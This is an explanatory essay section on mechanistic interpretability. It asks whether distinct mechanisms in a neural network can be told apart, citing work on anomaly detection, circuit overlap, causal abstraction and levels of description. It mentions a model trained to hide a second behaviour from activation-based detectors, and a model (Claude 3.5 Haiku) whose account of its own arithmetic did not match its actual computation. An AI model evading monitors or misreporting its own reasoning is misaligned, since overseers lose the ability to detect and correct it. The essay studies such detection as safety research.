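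### Whether distinct mechanisms can always be told apart

ARC's interest in such cases comes from a problem in AI safety. Suppose a model predicts what security cameras will show, and it predicts that a diamond will still be visible in an hour. The diamond may appear on camera because it is still in the vault, or because a thief has tampered with the cameras. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes to find the normal explanation for such predictions on trusted examples and then check whether it covers a new one. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.)

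When a language model writes a story in which a character answers a factual question wrongly, the model may lack the correct answer, or it may predict that the character wouldn't know it. ARC hopes to distinguish behaviours like these even when they involve the same parts of a model.

Its main conjecture is that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be told apart efficiently. Christiano knew of no counterexample. Primality testing comes closest, but good tests for primality exist. He still gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

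One reason to doubt the claim is that it would apply to every possible computation, including those of number theory. Another is that finding a mechanism may be easier than finding a way to tell it from its look-alikes. For many years, people had the Fermat test but no efficient test that would reliably catch Carmichael numbers. Mathematicians found such a test only in the 1970s, and a general method for improving the Fermat test would have to produce one without using any facts about numbers.

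Christiano also admits that "distinct mechanisms" has no precise definition. This makes it hard to recognise a counterexample, and he warns that people could redraw the categories to avoid one. The lack of a definition also limits the conjecture's use here, because we can't use a procedure for distinguishing two mechanisms to determine when there are two.

One of ARC's own examples shows that reasons can be counted in more than one way. A model asked whether at least one of two statements is true may output "yes" because it classifies the first as true, or because it classifies the second as true. ARC lists these as different mechanisms. But the network that returns the larger of two numbers could likewise output 5 because $a$ is 5 and larger, or because $b$ is. We can count these as two reasons, or as the single reason that 5 was the larger number.

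### Detectors for a second way of answering

Researchers can postpone the problem of definition by training a model to answer in two ways and testing whether a detector can tell them apart. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions labelled with names. The models were trained to answer correctly when the name came from one group ("Alice-like") and to use a faulty rule when it came from another ("Bob-like").

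Most of the detectors learned what the model's internal values look like on easy questions with four Alice-like names. The researchers then tested them on hard questions with new names from both groups. They scored each detector by the probability that it rates a random Bob-like prompt as more unusual than a random Alice-like one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Questions | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
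|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

On some other topics, Llama never learned to treat the two groups of names differently, so there was nothing to detect. It did learn to do so for populations and sentiment, so the low scores there are failures of the detectors. No detector worked well for every topic and both models.

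The detectors did about as well on questions where the correct method and the faulty rule give the same answer as on questions where the answers differ. One standard detector on Mistral scored 0.83 on the first kind and 0.79 on the second. It therefore detected more than wrong answers, as a test for different reasons behind the same output should.

But it is unclear what the high scores show. In an earlier version of the data, every normal prompt had the name Alice and every anomalous one had the name Bob, so a detector could succeed by detecting only the name. When Johnston and colleagues used 16 names for each group, detection became harder on most topics. Even then, success depended largely on how far apart the two groups' activations were, and different detectors that used activations mostly made the same distinctions. They seem to measure how unusual an activation state is, and any change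 to the input changes that state, whether or not the model also switches algorithms.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many slightly altered copies of a model's weights instead of using its activations. For each input, they record how the alterations change the model's loss, which measures how strongly the model still favours its original answer. If two inputs depend on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together. The method flags an input if its losses correlate only weakly with those of trusted inputs.

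This worked perfectly on an arithmetic model in which Alice judges sums correctly and Bob adds one to the first digit, so that for Bob 12 + 14 is 36. It also worked perfectly on a model trained to hide a second behaviour from detectors that use activations. One of those detectors scored 0.66 on that model. In another model, it separated two planted behaviours from each other and from normal responses.

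Dependence on different weights is better evidence for distinct mechanisms than an unusual activation state is. But the arithmetic test was easier than the earlier one, because it had no shift from easy to hard questions and used only the names Alice and Bob. The weights that read the name may account for some of the separation.

Another difficulty is that the arithmetic prompts grouped first by answer, "True" or "False", and only then by character. If weak correlation meant a different mechanism, the mechanisms would differ more between "True" and "False" answers than between Alice's rule and Bob's. The method would probably also fail to distinguish the two reasons a number can pass the Fermat test, since a small change to a shared step should affect primes and Carmichael numbers in much the same way.

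### Comparing algorithms without writing them down

The detectors look for a change of mechanism without defining one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva call a description of a network's algorithm an interpretation, and any network that fits the description an implementation. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

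More than one algorithm can fit the same network, so comparing one network with one description wouldn't be enough. Sun and Toneva instead compare sets of implementations, which lets researchers test whether two models share an algorithm before anyone has worked out what the algorithm is.

Their procedure makes variants of each of two models by altering components that don't matter for the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then tests whether a variant's internal representations are closer to those of another variant of the same model or to those of the other model. The distance depends on how well linear transformations can map each set of representations to the other.

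If the two models use the same algorithm, a variant should be closer to its own sibling only about half the time. In each of $n$ rounds, the procedure makes one such comparison for each model. If $s$ is the number of comparisons in which the sibling is at least as close, the score, called congruity, is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

With 100 rounds there are 200 comparisons. Congruity is 1 if the sibling is closer in 100 of them, 0.5 if it is closer in 150, and 0 if it is closer in all 200.

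To check this, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and then check the result, for example by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates by counting or comparing. Sun and Toneva turned each program into 100 transformers with different weights and sizes, each at least 96% accurate.

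Transformers built from the same program ("siblings") had high congruity. The average was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. A score of 0.43 would result if siblings were closer in about 79% of comparisons, and 0.01 if they were closer in 99.5%. The measure therefore detects that the sorting programs are related, but it can't be used to decide whether they are four algorithms or four versions of one.

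The second test used IOI. Earlier work had found that GPT-2 small and medium use the same circuit for this task and that the Pythia models use a different one. The test agreed with those findings. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them, and the pattern held for Pythia models of very different sizes.

It is weaker evidence than the test with hand-written programs, because models in the same family also have similar designs and training data, which could make their representations alike whatever algorithm they use. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models can learn similar representations of numbers while differing fundamentally in functional structure, so similar representations don't guarantee a shared algorithm.

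### Two kinds of input in one model

Congruity compares two models on the same task, but our question is about two kinds of input to one model. GPT-2 small handles both ABBA and BABA prompts, so it trivially implements whatever algorithm it uses for each. We therefore have to adapt the definition to something like "every change to the model that preserves how it handles ABBA prompts also preserves how it handles BABA prompts, and vice versa."

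To test this, researchers would make separate variants for each word order, altering only components that don't matter for that order. They would also need to pair each ABBA prompt with a BABA prompt, for instance one with the same names in the same roles, because the distance measure needs matching items. They would need a baseline from two batches of ABBA prompts as well. Sun and Toneva compared two tasks inside GPT-2, identifying parts of speech and ordinary next-token prediction. They got a congruity of 0.48 for tokens of all kinds, higher than the average between different sorting programs, so a score from one setting can't serve as a threshold in another.

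The result would also depend on which changes the researchers tried. The variants for IOI came from altering heads outside the known circuit, and ten such variants are a tiny sample of the networks that might run the same algorithm. None of them does the same work with different heads. Making variants this way within one model would be close to the transfer test, since both test whether the parts that matter for one kind of input are enough for the other.

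Unlike transfer, congruity can count two opposite settings of one signal, such as singular and plural, as one algorithm, because a linear transformation can reverse the signal's direction. But allowing this reversal could also hide a real difference, because later components in the same model read particular directions, and reversing a signal changes what they do.

### Four predictors and four circuits

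The question is easier to answer when researchers know which algorithms are possible. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict the next item in sequences generated by a fixed set of Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next item depend only on the current one.

A network can base its predictions on how often single states occur or on which states follow which. In the sequence A B A C A B A, the most frequent state is A, so the first approach predicts another A. But A has been followed by B twice and C once, so the second predicts B. The network can also generalise from the sequence alone or use the sequence to identify which memorised chain produced it.

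These choices give four predictors, each with its own formula, so the researchers could see which one a network's outputs matched. They then mean-ablated one connection at a time and found four circuits.

| Predictor | First attention layer | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Generalise from single states | Averages over the sequence | Turn the frequencies into a prediction |
| Memorise, using single states | Averages over the sequence | Use the frequencies and the current state to retrieve a stored chain's probabilities |
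| Generalise from pairs | Attends to the previous state | Find earlier occurrences of the current state and average what followed |
| Memorise, using pairs | Attends to the previous state | Average over all pairs to identify the chain, then retrieve its probabilities |

The two circuits that use pairs begin in the same way, but only one uses the result to retrieve a memorised chain. Their algorithms are therefore clearly different, although someone who looked only at the first layer would count one mechanism.

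The same study has a good example of one circuit in two states. In the circuit that memorises using pairs, the second attention layer writes a vector that identifies the chain. When Gibson and colleagues patched this vector from a run on a chain B sequence into a run on a chain A sequence, the network predicted according to chain B. The circuit follows the same procedure for both chains, and only the chain identified by the vector changes.

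However, knowing the predictor isn't always enough to know the mechanism. In a simplified model, the layout of the memorising circuit can also generalise from pairs under some conditions, so two different mechanisms could give the same predictions.

The four circuits appear at different stages of training and with different numbers of chains, so the study doesn't show one finished network switching between them from input to input. With fewer than about 94 chains, networks went on to memorise, and with more they abruptly began to generalise from pairs. The researchers explain this as a competition between circuits inside one network, whose prediction is roughly a weighted mixture of theirs:

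$$\hat{\pi} \approx \vartheta\,\hat{\pi}_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat{\pi}_b.$$

If the weight $\vartheta$ is 0.7, both circuits contribute to the same prediction, so it would be misleading to say that the network uses only one of them.

### Two pathways for one sum

Large models also use several mechanisms at once. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another looks up the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

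When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The tracing showed no sign of this method, so a model's own account is poor evidence about which algorithm it used.

The tracing relies on a more interpretable replacement model that only approximates the original, and it gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They therefore tested some of its results in the original model. One test used a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where the model has to compute the year, 1995. The same lookup for 6 and 9 was active there, and when the researchers replaced it with the lookup for 9 and 9, the model's output changed to 1998.

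A citation and a sum can therefore share a lookup even though the model needs different steps to find the numbers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes similar sharing in Llama, where features found on ordinary addition also controlled the answers to questions about cyclic concepts such as months. August is the eighth month, so six months later would be month 14, which the model still has to convert to February.

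We could reasonably call the two pathways for 36 + 59 parts of one algorithm rather than two mechanisms, because neither gives the answer without the other. Another example from Lindsey and colleagues is harder to describe that way. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model gets from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but it also has a direct route from Dallas to Austin, and either route could produce the answer.

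When we ask "one circuit or two?", we assume that the model uses a single mechanism on each input, which we can then compare with the mechanism it uses on the other. Suppose that the two-step route provides 80% of the support for the right answer on one prompt and the shortcut provides 20%, and that these shares are reversed on another prompt. The model uses both routes on both prompts, yet it clearly doesn't reach its answers in the same way. Measuring how much each route contributes on each prompt, for instance by blocking one route at a time, would be more informative. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, similarly recommend asking which kinds of mechanism carry out a given task within a model, since simple heuristics can operate alongside more sophisticated methods.

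Measuring contributions still requires deciding what counts as one route. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes addition in three mid-sized models as a single "Clock" algorithm, which works on numbers arranged along a helix. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a model that computes several remainders in parallel and then combines them. For 6 + 8, the remainders after division by 5 are 1 and 3, which add up to 4. The remainders after division by 10 are 6 and 8, which add up to 14, leaving a remainder of 4. We could call each of these sums a mechanism, or call all of them together one algorithm for addition.

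## The view that there is no answer until a level of description is fixed

Whether several remainders make several mechanisms or one algorithm depends on how finely we describe the model. Sceptics think the same is true of every "one circuit or two?" question, and that none has an answer until we specify a level of description. In the same way, we can't say whether two people live in the same place until we know whether "place" means a street or a city.

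### Blocks or neurons

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani looked for circuits at two levels of detail in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. At the coarse level, the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, with 234 to 1,188 per model. At the fine level, the units were single MLP neurons, with at least 229,000 per model.

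For each prompt, the researchers ranked the units by importance and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. A task's circuit consisted of the units found in at least half of its 1,000 prompt circuits. They measured how much of each prompt's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. They also measured how much more accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit than when they ablated another task's. They did this with two methods of estimating importance, EAP-IG and RelP.

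| Units | Method | Share of a prompt's circuit found in the task's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

With heads and blocks as units, different addition prompts largely share a circuit, but the circuits for other tasks matter almost as much for addition as its own circuit does. With neurons as units, the circuits for different tasks are clearly different, but few neurons recur across the prompts of a single task. IOI is an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit did not change accuracy on IOI. Two researchers who choose different units can therefore both be right while disagreeing about whether two tasks use the same circuit in the same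 model.

Some of the sharing at the coarse level occurs because there are few MLP blocks to choose from. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads, so 10% of its units is about 23. In the Gemma circuits found with EAP-IG, more than 93% of the units were MLP blocks. Two circuits that each contain 22 of the 26 blocks must share at least 18, whatever the tasks are.

The low figure for neurons also depends on a cut-off. A neuron that appears in the circuits for 49% of a task's prompts isn't counted as part of the task's circuit, so the 3.9% figure may understate how many neurons two prompts share. Even the coarse circuits look less consistent under a stricter cut-off. When Li and Subramani required a unit to appear in every prompt's circuit, the average share for heads and blocks under EAP-IG fell to 38.5%.

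They also tested circuits made of features in Gemma 2 2B. A separate network finds these features by splitting the model's activations into many directions. The feature circuits were about as specific to their tasks as neuron circuits, and only slightly more consistent. So switching from neurons to features did not produce circuits that were both consistent and specific.

A description in terms of heads and blocks can still reveal a difference between tasks. The researchers compared pairs of circuits and ablated only the components that one had and the other lacked. Ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive components damaged performance on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

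### Two methods for one task

EAP-IG estimates the effect of patching each unit by multiplying the change in the unit's activation by a gradient averaged over several points between two inputs. RelP replaces the gradient with a relevance score that it passes backward through the layers while keeping total relevance constant.

Both methods are supposed to measure the importance of components, but their scores on the same prompts had a rank correlation of only 0.36. The two methods' circuits of heads and blocks for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so by this measure changing the method changes the circuit more than changing the task does.

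Suppose we find an ABBA circuit with EAP-IG and a BABA circuit with RelP, and their overlap is 0.23. This is hardly evidence that word order matters, because the circuits from the two methods might overlap just as little on ABBA prompts alone. Now suppose we use EAP-IG for both word orders and the overlap is 0.56. This isn't much evidence of a shared mechanism either, since the circuits for addition and science questions might overlap about as much.

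To interpret the overlap between two tasks' circuits, we need to know how much circuits overlap when found by repeated searches on one task, and how much they overlap when the tasks are unrelated. Li and Subramani note that earlier studies of shared circuits, including the comparison of IOI with Colored Objects, took shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm without ruling out that every task needs those components.

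Using one method throughout makes comparisons fairer, but we still have to choose the method. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that a connection's importance varies from prompt to prompt in GPT-2 small even when researchers calculate it exactly. Circuit searches average importance over a limited number of prompts and apply a cut-off, so a connection just above the cut-off in one sample can fall just below it in another. The paper counts all connections equally, and notes that weighting them might reveal a stable core.

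### Eighty-five circuits for one function

Better methods could converge on *the* circuit for a task only if only one exists. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran each part of the network with everything else removed, and 85 of these parts got every answer right.

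They then tried to interpret each of the 85 circuits as a set of logic gates, such as AND and OR. They worked through the layers, listing every gate that each neuron's activity could represent. On average, a circuit had about 536 complete interpretations, or roughly 45,500 in total across all the circuits.

One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose that it computes $1 + a - b$. It gives 2 when only $a$ is on, 0 when only $b$ is on, and 1 otherwise. If we set a threshold between 1 and 2, a value above it means "only $a$ is on". If we set the threshold between 0 and 1, a value below it means "only $b$ is on". A second neuron that computes $1 + b - a$ can detect the other case. Both interpretations explain the output on all four inputs, but they differ on which neuron detects which case. A third interpretation, that the neuron represents the difference between $a$ and $b$, may seem more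 natural, but it doesn't refute the other two.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction. They started with two algorithms for exclusive or and looked for groups of neurons that might represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test each group, they patched in its neurons' values from another input and checked whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

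All of these descriptions fit perfectly, so we can't use fit to choose between them. More data wouldn't help much, since the function has only four possible inputs apart from noise. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't narrow the explanations to one either. Méloux and colleagues also ask why, even if there were a single smallest circuit, we should reject a completely different explanation merely because it uses one more neuron.

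As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations across circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. Language models perform many functions, so they may have fewer alternative interpretations, although nobody can count all their circuits to check.

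This is a serious problem for comparing two kinds of input. If ABBA prompts had 85 perfect circuits and BABA prompts had another 85, a researcher might be able to choose one pair that overlaps heavily and another that hardly overlaps at all.

### Two IOI circuits with little in common

Similarly, in GPT-2 small, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found one circuit for IOI and then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one on every prompt when all other connections were set to zero. They shared only 96 connections, an overlap of 0.04, compared with about 0.02 for random circuits of the same sizes. Across 20 such searches, the circuits used 7,382 different connections, and only 11 of these were in every circuit.

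This is less surprising given how many circuits there are to choose from. If 30 connections each make the right name slightly more likely, and any ten are enough, there are about 30 million ways to choose ten. Chen and colleagues prove that many different circuits can produce nearly the same result, assuming the effects of connections roughly add up.

However, their test measures only whether the right name scores higher than the wrong one. Using another search method, they compared this test with one that required circuits to match all of the model's predictions. The lowest overlap between two circuits was 0.06 under the easier test and 0.34 under the stricter one. A stricter definition of the behaviour therefore allows less variation between circuits, but it still doesn't pick out a single one.

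It is also doubtful that both of the nearly separate circuits describe what the model normally does. Removing the first circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to 46%, slightly worse than guessing, even though about 93% of the second circuit's connections remained and that circuit can do the task perfectly by itself. Either the 96 shared connections are disproportionately important, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is off.

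Chen and colleagues also found three connections that alone got 86.7% of IOI prompts right. When they banned these three, searches on a mixture of ABBA and BABA prompts found no circuit more than 80% accurate, but searches on either word order alone still found good circuits. Whether the three connections seem essential therefore depends on whether IOI is treated as one task or two.

This may be because splitting the dataset changes what a circuit has to do. On ABBA prompts alone, a circuit can get the right answers by always choosing the first name, without finding the recipient. Similarly, copying $a$ gives the larger of two numbers if the dataset includes only inputs where $a$ is larger.

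### Any network, any algorithm

If circuits vary this much, perhaps we should compare algorithms instead. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether an algorithm correctly describes a network. It uses an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into new coordinates and assigns some of them to each variable in the algorithm. The map must be reversible so that researchers can change a variable and convert the result back into activations. The algorithm passes if the network then gives the output the algorithm predicts.

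For IOI, the algorithm might have one variable that records whether the recipient is the first or the second name. If the prompt names Mary first and John second, and Mary is the recipient, changing the variable from "first" to "second" should change the output from "Mary" to "John".

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task describes any network that meets five assumptions:

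- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order of layers, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

In outline, the proof works because a complicated map can act as a lookup table. Each input has its own activations, so the map can assign them the values that the algorithm's variables should have for that input. When a researcher changes a variable, the reverse map can return activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires, since such activations always exist. The network itself therefore never has to calculate the variables.

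In an experiment with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters, the researchers used a separate neural network as the map. They achieved perfect alignment with the IOI algorithm in models of every size, even untrained ones with random weights. The untrained models don't meet the theorem's last assumption because they can't do IOI, so the map must have supplied most of what they lacked.

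With unrestricted maps, GPT-2 small could therefore match an algorithm that treats both word orders alike, and equally well match one with a separate procedure for each. (Causal abstraction comes in several versions. *Parasite Features* (2026) notes that some of them allow information to be hidden in the activations in this way.)

### Answers that depend on a level

All this makes a strong case that the answer depends on our choices, but that doesn't mean there is no answer. A passenger sitting on a moving train is moving relative to the ground and at rest relative to the carriage. Both statements are true, and we don't need to decide which describes the passenger's real motion.

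Likewise, Li and Subramani's findings about components and neurons don't contradict each other. Each gives a definite answer for one kind of unit, and each could have turned out differently.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives an example of informative answers at two levels. The researchers had five Pythia models complete a repeated word sequence by copying the word that followed it earlier. They varied how common the words were and extracted 75 circuits. Circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, but so did circuits from repeated searches on words of the same frequency.

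These differences mostly stopped mattering when the researchers tested what the connections did. Connections found only for words of one frequency also helped with words of other frequencies. In every model except the smallest, connections shared across most of the frequencies recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The circuits contained different connections, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that the models copied rare and common words differently.

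To check whether the test could give a different result, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. The same procedure then found differences in both the circuits' connections and what the circuits could do.

Even here, the choice of level could hide the result. A circuit can appear up to 85 percentage points more accurate if it includes all the outgoing connections of its components instead of only the selected ones, which makes it harder to see which connections matter. The study also didn't compare token positions or features inside a component, so it doesn't rule out differences in either.

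Once we state the level of description, "one circuit" and "two circuits" can predict different experimental results. But the choice between them shouldn't depend on arbitrary decisions, and stating a decision openly doesn't make it less arbitrary. If a researcher can change the answer by counting neurons instead of attention heads, they need a reason to count one or the other.

### Which maps to allow

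One reply to the theorem is to restrict the alignment maps. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, alignment under linear maps improved as the model learned IOI and came close to perfect only at the end of training. With this restriction, the claim that a network runs a certain algorithm can be false, so it is no longer trivial.

A reasonable argument for linear maps is that attention heads and MLP blocks read the residual stream through matrices, so a linear map picks out information that a later component can read directly. But a model could still use nonlinear variables, especially if several layers work together to extract them. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even they can learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues find linear maps intuitively appealing but say they can't formally justify the preference, and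 they recommend deciding case by case.

Philosophers have discussed a version of this problem for decades. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if we may match a physical system's states to a program's states however we like, almost anything can count as running almost any program. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the same causal relations as the program's parts. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the theorem is a stronger challenge than Putnam and Searle's argument because it already includes causal tests.

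In one example, the right restriction is far from obvious. The task is to take two pairs of items and check whether the items match in both pairs or in neither. One program compares the items in the first pair, compares the items in the second, and then compares the two results. Another program compares the first pair but computes the final answer directly from all four items, without comparing the second pair separately.

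We can still recover the missing comparison from the second program. The second pair matches if the first pair matches and the final answer is "yes", or if the first pair differs and the final answer is "no". Otherwise it differs. A sufficiently permissive map therefore lets us say that the second program runs the first program. But to change one comparison without affecting the other, an experimenter has to replace the rule that computes the final answer.

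Some philosophers would exclude such cases by requiring "natural" parts or an independent account of what a system represents. Geiger and colleagues prefer to accept them as implementations in a minimal sense, because such cases give an experimenter control of the system, at least in principle. But the researchers deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. A good explanation should also help predict what the system will do on new inputs.

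For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces using the first program, we would expect her to succeed with arrows too, once she can tell up from down. We would have no reason to expect this if she were using an arbitrary lookup table.

An alignment map can also be tested by how well it predicts results on new prompts, which doesn't require assuming linearity. Sutter and colleagues' maps for IOI worked on new prompts with familiar names, but a map trained on some names scored poorly on prompts with others, so it matters how much the test prompts differ from the training prompts. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions to vary between kinds of system and task. They know of small networks that store sequences non-linearly, but of no variable in a pretrained large language model that has been shown to need a non-linear map.

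These restrictions address the theorem better than the result of Méloux and colleagues, who found 159 perfect matches using simple maps. They assigned groups of neurons to variables and divided the neurons' values into high and low. Even if we rule out maps that perform the network's computation themselves, we can still have several acceptable algorithms, or several places in the network where one algorithm could be.

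### Letting the purpose choose

Perhaps we don't need one correct level of description. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, criticise the assumption that a network has a single true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating only one of them as the real mechanism. They can treat a neuron's firing as a simple event when describing a brain circuit, and explain the same firing in terms of ion channels when studying the neuron itself. Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand, predict and control a system for a particular purpose.

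This gives Li and Subramani's results a practical use. Someone who wants to disable addition without harming other abilities needs parts specific to addition, and neuron circuits are much better for this than circuits of heads and blocks. A researcher studying machinery that the model uses for many tasks may prefer the coarser circuits of heads and blocks, since their overlap could reflect useful general operations rather than a failure of the method. In Llama-3.2-3B, three heads and 14 MLP blocks appeared in all six task circuits, and two of those heads attended to relevant words whatever the task.

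But a purpose doesn't always determine one level. Someone who wants to predict a model's behaviour on new prompts might reasonably compare algorithms, signals or the transfer of whole circuits. Rai and colleagues found that circuits often transfer poorly even between variants of one task. A purpose can also leave the details open. Someone who wants to disable addition has a reason to look at small units, but that goal doesn't determine whether to keep the top 10% of neurons or the top 5%, or which inputs to use when splitting the weights into pieces.

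Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, suggest treating the level of description as a hypothesis. If one neuron seems to explain a behaviour, researchers should check whether the other neurons alone still carry the relevant information. If a large group of neurons seems to explain it, they should check whether a small part is enough. They should also look for what stays the same when the training run, model size or task changes. An algorithm may stay the same while different heads carry it out.

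This makes the choice of level partly empirical. In the copying experiments, repeated searches found different connections that performed the same function, which is a good reason not to identify the mechanism with one exact set of connections. But stability can't be the only standard. Circuits made mostly of MLP blocks are stable partly because they include so many of the blocks, and they differ little from task to task.

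The strongest sceptical conclusion, that no comparison of circuits can be right or wrong, therefore fails. A weaker conclusion still holds, because well-supported answers at different levels can disagree and nothing yet makes one level correct for every purpose. If one researcher says that addition and science questions share a circuit of MLP blocks and another says that they use different neurons, neither is mistaken. They disagree about the model only if both also claim that their own units determine what a circuit is.

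## How the criteria judge the same problem posed in different formats

Reworded problems are useful for comparing the views because researchers have applied several of the criteria to nearly the same behaviour and reached different verdicts. One case is the arithmetic example from the beginning, in which all 13 models that de Varda and colleagues tested did best with digits. The models did much worse with English words and worse still with Spanish and Italian words, where their median accuracies were 17.9% and 6.8%.

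To find each format's circuit, the researchers paired every problem with a copy that swaps plus and minus, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. They recorded the model's answers to both, right or wrong, and estimated how much each MLP neuron, at the last token of the prompt, contributes to the preference for one answer over the other. They took the top 1% of neurons as the format's circuit. Models get most of the number-word problems wrong, so using the correct answers instead would mean searching for a circuit that the model wasn't using.

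On average, the English circuit had an overlap of 0.145 with the same model's digit circuit, compared with 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. Models whose English circuit was closer to their digit circuit tended to be more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian. With only 13 models, the Italian correlation could be due to chance.

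### Two readings of one overlap

Suppose each circuit has 1,000 neurons. An overlap of 0.145 means that they share about 253 neurons, or a quarter of each circuit, since 253 / (2,000 − 253) = 0.145. Two random sets, each containing 1% of a model's neurons, would share about 1% of their members, here ten neurons, for an overlap of 10 / 1,990, or 0.005. The observed overlap is nearly 30 times as large.

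Someone who identifies circuits by their components could reasonably say that the circuits are mostly distinct, because three quarters of the neurons differ, while someone else could reasonably say that they are substantially shared, because the overlap is far above chance.

Random sets are also a weak baseline, because some neurons may matter whenever a model is about to output a number, even one copied from the prompt. Like other overlaps, 0.145 is hard to interpret without the figures for such a copying task and for two separate batches of digit problems.

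The results for single problems are more informative than the averages. For each number-word problem, de Varda and colleagues added up the importance scores of the neurons in the digit circuit. In 12 of the 13 models, this total was significantly higher on the English problems that the model solved than on those it failed. Models almost always failed when the total was very low, and they did better but still made many mistakes when it was high.

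The importance scores are estimates, so the researchers also patched the neurons directly. They ran the model on the copy with swapped signs, gave the digit-circuit neurons their values from the original problem in the same format, and measured how far the model's preference moved back toward its original answer. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, the preference moved further on problems the model could solve than on problems it could not, and the relation was statistically significant in 32.

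This comes close to a transfer test, because it measures how well a circuit found on digits works for number words. How much of the digit circuit a model uses seems to vary even within a single format. It may use much of the circuit for one sum in English words and very little for the next, in which case neither "one circuit" nor "two circuits" describes the whole format. De Varda and colleagues caution that they measured which neurons the formats engage and can't infer what those neurons compute. The result therefore doesn't settle whether the formats share an algorithm.

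### Symbols, word problems and Python

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* concludes more confidently that failures in one format come mostly from different activation states of a shared circuit. The researchers posed the same calculations as symbolic expressions, word problems and Python code. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those that ranked high enough in all three.

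In Llama-3-8B, the shared neurons were nearly enough for addition and subtraction when the lists had about 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Ablating only the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while ablating equally many random ones had little effect. These tests left all the attention heads and the first 16 layers intact, so they couldn't detect differences between formats in how the numbers reach the shared neurons.

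The two studies differ in several other ways.

| | Digits and number words | Symbols, word problems and code |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 13, from six families | Three, all Llama-3 |
| What changes | The numbers themselves | Mainly the text around them |
| Neurons considered | All layers, last token | Later layers only, last token |
| Cut-off | Top 1% of the whole model | A set number per layer |
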